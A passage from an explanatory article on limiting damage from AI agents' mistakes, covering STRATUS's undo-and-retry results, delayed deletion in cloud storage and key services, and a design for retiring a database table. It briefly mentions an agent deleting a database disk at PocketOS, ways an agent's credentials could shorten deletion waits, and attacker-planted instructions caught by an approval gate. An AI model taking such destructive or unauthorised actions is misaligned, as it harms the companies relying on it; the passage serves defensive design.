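| Agent | AIOpsLab, 13 faults repaired | ITBench, 18 faults repaired |
|---|---|---|
| STRATUS | 69.2% | 50.0% |
| STRATUS, retrying without undo | 23.1% | 50.0% |
| STRATUS, one attempt only | 15.4% | 11.1% |
| The benchmark's own agent | 46.2% | 9.2% |

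Undo increased the number of problems STRATUS repaired on AIOpsLab from three to nine. Without it, each new attempt started with whatever damage the last one had left. Undo made no difference on ITBench, because in eight problems the injected fault disappeared when STRATUS restarted the affected program. A restart leaves little to undo, and it wouldn't fix a lasting fault such as a wrong setting.

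Thirteen faults is a small sample, and the AIOpsLab result was sensitive to the model's settings. When the researchers made GPT-4o's answers slightly more random, the repair rate fell to 51.3 per cent. STRATUS also took nearly four times as long as the benchmark's own agent and cost about four times as much. The tests measured how many faults the agents repaired, not how often a failed attempt left the system worse.

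Some of the same researchers later tested STRATUS with a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports that STRATUS repaired 78.5 per cent of 90 faults, compared with 75.6 per cent for Claude Code using the same model. The researchers credit undo and retry, but a comparison between two different agents can't isolate the effect of undo. When they added brief, unrelated disturbances, STRATUS fell to 61.1 per cent, while Claude Code scored 76.3 per cent. They also found that agents tend to pursue the first plausible anomaly. A severity score could add to this problem, since an unrelated alert might make the system undo a good repair.

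*Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extends undo to outside services by putting a program between the agent and a remote database. For each change, the program saves the affected rows, makes the change and records which rows it touched, all in one transaction. An undo restores the old rows and removes any new ones. The program refuses in advance any request it can't make reversible. On 50 database tasks, this added about 3 per cent to the running time.

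After a rollback, an agent also needs a record of what it tried, or it may repeat the mistake. Planarian leaves that record in the agent's context, and *AgentRewind* (2026) keeps a separate memory of earlier attempts.

Other designs restrict what the agent can do. *Rebooting Microreboot* (2026) gives the agent only seven kinds of repair. *ARBITER* (2026) allows four. After two of these, it monitors the system and restores the earlier state if fewer programs are ready to work. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting memory, found that only 27 offered any kind of rollback.

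### Deletion that waits

Cloud providers delay some deletions whether or not an agent is involved. The simplest version hides the data. Akamai's *Use Object Lock to protect data* explains that an ordinary delete command on its storage service can add a marker that removes the file from listings but keeps its versions. Google's store for secrets, such as passwords and tokens, has an optional delay before it destroys them. Trend Micro shows how to set that delay with an ordinary update command, so an agent that can update a secret can presumably shorten the delay.

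Destroying an encryption key is more dangerous, because everything encrypted with it becomes unreadable. AWS's *schedule_key_deletion* describes a default wait of 30 days, but whoever schedules the deletion can shorten it to seven. A company can set a longer minimum by policy. According to AWS's *Control access to key deletion*, any user with full administrator access can already schedule and cancel deletions. An agent with that access could probably remove the company's policy too, but it couldn't shorten the wait to less than seven days.

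In Google Cloud, the wait between scheduling a key's destruction and destroying it is set when the key is created. Google Cloud's *Key version states* gives a default of 30 days and a minimum of 24 hours for most keys, and the wait can't be changed later. According to *Control key version destruction*, a company can require a longer minimum for new keys and can require someone to disable a key before scheduling its destruction.

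Storage locks protect data until a set date, and AWS offers two kinds. In governance mode, users with a special permission can still delete the data early. In compliance mode, nobody can delete the data early or shorten the lock, not even the root user, who has the most power over the account. Anyone with permission to set retention dates can still extend the lock.

| Protection | Who can shorten the wait | Could an agent's credentials allow it? |
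|---|---|---|
| Delete marker without a lock | Anyone allowed to delete old versions | Yes, with that permission |
| AWS encryption key | Whoever schedules the deletion, down to seven days or the company's minimum | Yes, within those limits |
| Google Cloud encryption key | Nobody, once the key exists | No |
| AWS lock, governance mode | Users with a special permission | Only with that permission |
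| AWS lock, compliance mode | Nobody | No |

A router can restore its old settings unless an engineer confirms the new ones, which undoes a mistake even if nobody notices it. A delayed deletion goes ahead unless somebody stops it, so it helps only if someone notices the mistake in time. AWS makes that more likely by disabling an encryption key as soon as someone schedules its deletion, so programs that still need the key fail while an administrator can still cancel. But an agent that schedules the wrong key for deletion causes an outage immediately, although the data survives.

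### Fourteen days for the old table

Suppose the migration gate has the faulty rule that only counts rows, so it accepts the copy with the empty phone number column. The gate no longer drops the old table. It asks a separate program, the cleaner, to retire it:

```
On a request to retire the old table:
  rename it, withdraw permission to read it, and record the date

Drop the table only when:
        14 days have passed since the recorded date
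        nobody has placed a hold on it

If the date is missing or unreadable, keep the table
```

Anyone can place a hold, including the agent, but only the engineer can lift one. Nobody can shorten the fourteen days.

The cleaner needs its own database account. In PostgreSQL, renaming a table requires owning it, and an owner can also drop it, so an agent with the right to rename the table could drop it without waiting. The cleaner's account should therefore own the table, and the gate should retire it through a stored function that can't drop tables.

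The website moves to the new table at 2 a.m. on Tuesday. At 10 a.m. on Friday, someone in customer service complains that the phone numbers are missing. The engineer places a hold, gets access to the retired table and copies its phone numbers into the rows that lack one. If she put the whole old table back, she would lose the records of about 1,600 new customers, based on the earlier assumption of twenty signups an hour.

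Withdrawing permission to read the table works like disabling a key: any program that still uses the table fails while the data still exists. But a fourteen-day wait may not reveal that the monthly sales report uses the table. If the migration happens on the 3rd, the cleaner drops the table on the 17th and the report fails on the first of the next month. A 35-day wait would always include the first of a month.

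The cleaner's delay also doesn't protect the old table if someone deletes the disk that stores the database, as the agent did at PocketOS. The engineer could guard against this by keeping a copy of the table in a separate storage account, under a compliance lock that lasts as long as the delay.

### What undo can't reach

Undo and delayed deletion can't recall the invoices that the billing program sent at 3:15. The company can send corrections, but four thousand customers have already seen the first version. Disclosed data is even harder to fix, because nobody can make an outsider forget it. A delay can help with messages only if it comes before they are sent. For example, the billing program could hold its invoices until nine in the morning.

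Payments can be just as final, since a company that asks for its money back may not get it if the recipient has already withdrawn it. In *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, Bhatia and Neuman (2026) imagine an agent that pays a holding deposit on a flat. The letting agency's agent then demands the tenant's complete bank history and biometric identification, so a security monitor rightly stops the application, and the tenant loses the deposit. They propose that a permission to act should include a compensating action. That would help with a refundable booking, but not with a deposit that the tenant forfeits under its terms.

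An undo can also erase work that other people have done since the snapshot. Waghmare and Sufi tested three ways to reverse an agent's edit to a text file after someone else had changed the file. Restoring the saved copy recovered the original text but erased the other person's work. Restoring it only if nobody else had changed the file protected that work but left the agent's edit in place. Merging the versions kept the other person's work when it was in a separate paragraph, and left overlapping edits for someone to resolve. Planarian relies on the assumption that nobody else changes the data the agent uses, which would rarely be true of a live customer table.

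### Storage, erasure and risk

Keeping the old table is usually cheap. At ten cents per gigabyte a month, 500 gigabytes would cost about $23 for fourteen days. Locked storage can cost more. The cloud consultancy DoiT explains that customers normally stop paying for a file by deleting it, and a compliance lock prevents that. If a faulty agent locked ten terabytes for ten years at two cents per gigabyte a month, the company would owe about $24,000. An agent that writes to locked storage should therefore not be able to choose when the lock expires.

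The law can also require deletion. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have their personal data erased without undue delay, and companies normally have a month to respond to a request. A fourteen-day wait fits within that month, but a ten-year lock on customer records may not be lawful. If a customer asks for erasure on day five, the company has to delete her data from the retired table as well, and a later repair must not copy her phone number back.

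One solution is to encrypt each customer's records with a separate key and destroy that key on request, which makes every copy unreadable, including locked ones. AWS keeps the key for at least seven days after a deletion request, during which an administrator can cancel the deletion.

Undo can fail too. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) warns that a compensating action may not work, and that an agent returned to an earlier state can conflict with other agents that have continued working. STRATUS's proof assumes that every undo restores the earlier state exactly, which Chen and colleagues admit is difficult in practice. If each undo worked 99 per cent of the time and failures were independent, undoing an attempt with 20 changes would carry an 18 per cent chance of at least one failure.

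Bhatia and Neuman also suspect, but have not tested, that easy, reliable recovery will lead developers to weaken the checks they make beforehand. If undo fully repaired nine mistakes in ten, people would have to make ten times as many mistakes to cause as much lasting damage as they would without it. But this assumes the extra mistakes are equally reversible, and a developer who gets used to undo may also become careless about actions it can't reverse, such as sending email.

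STRATUS takes more risks by design. It retried at least once in more than 80 per cent of the AIOpsLab problems, and on a real service each failed attempt could have caused disruption until the undo finished.

Waghmare and Sufi's replay of recorded runs suggests that undo may not spare people many interruptions. When the gate stopped asking about changes to files it could restore from a backup, it dropped 15 approval requests, 14 of them in runs where an attacker had planted instructions. The gate still stopped every harmful action the researchers could trace, but the harmless runs had only one fewer interruption out of 1,904. For the migration, the engineer should keep the full comparison before the cleaner retires the table, because the fourteen days help only with mistakes that somebody notices.
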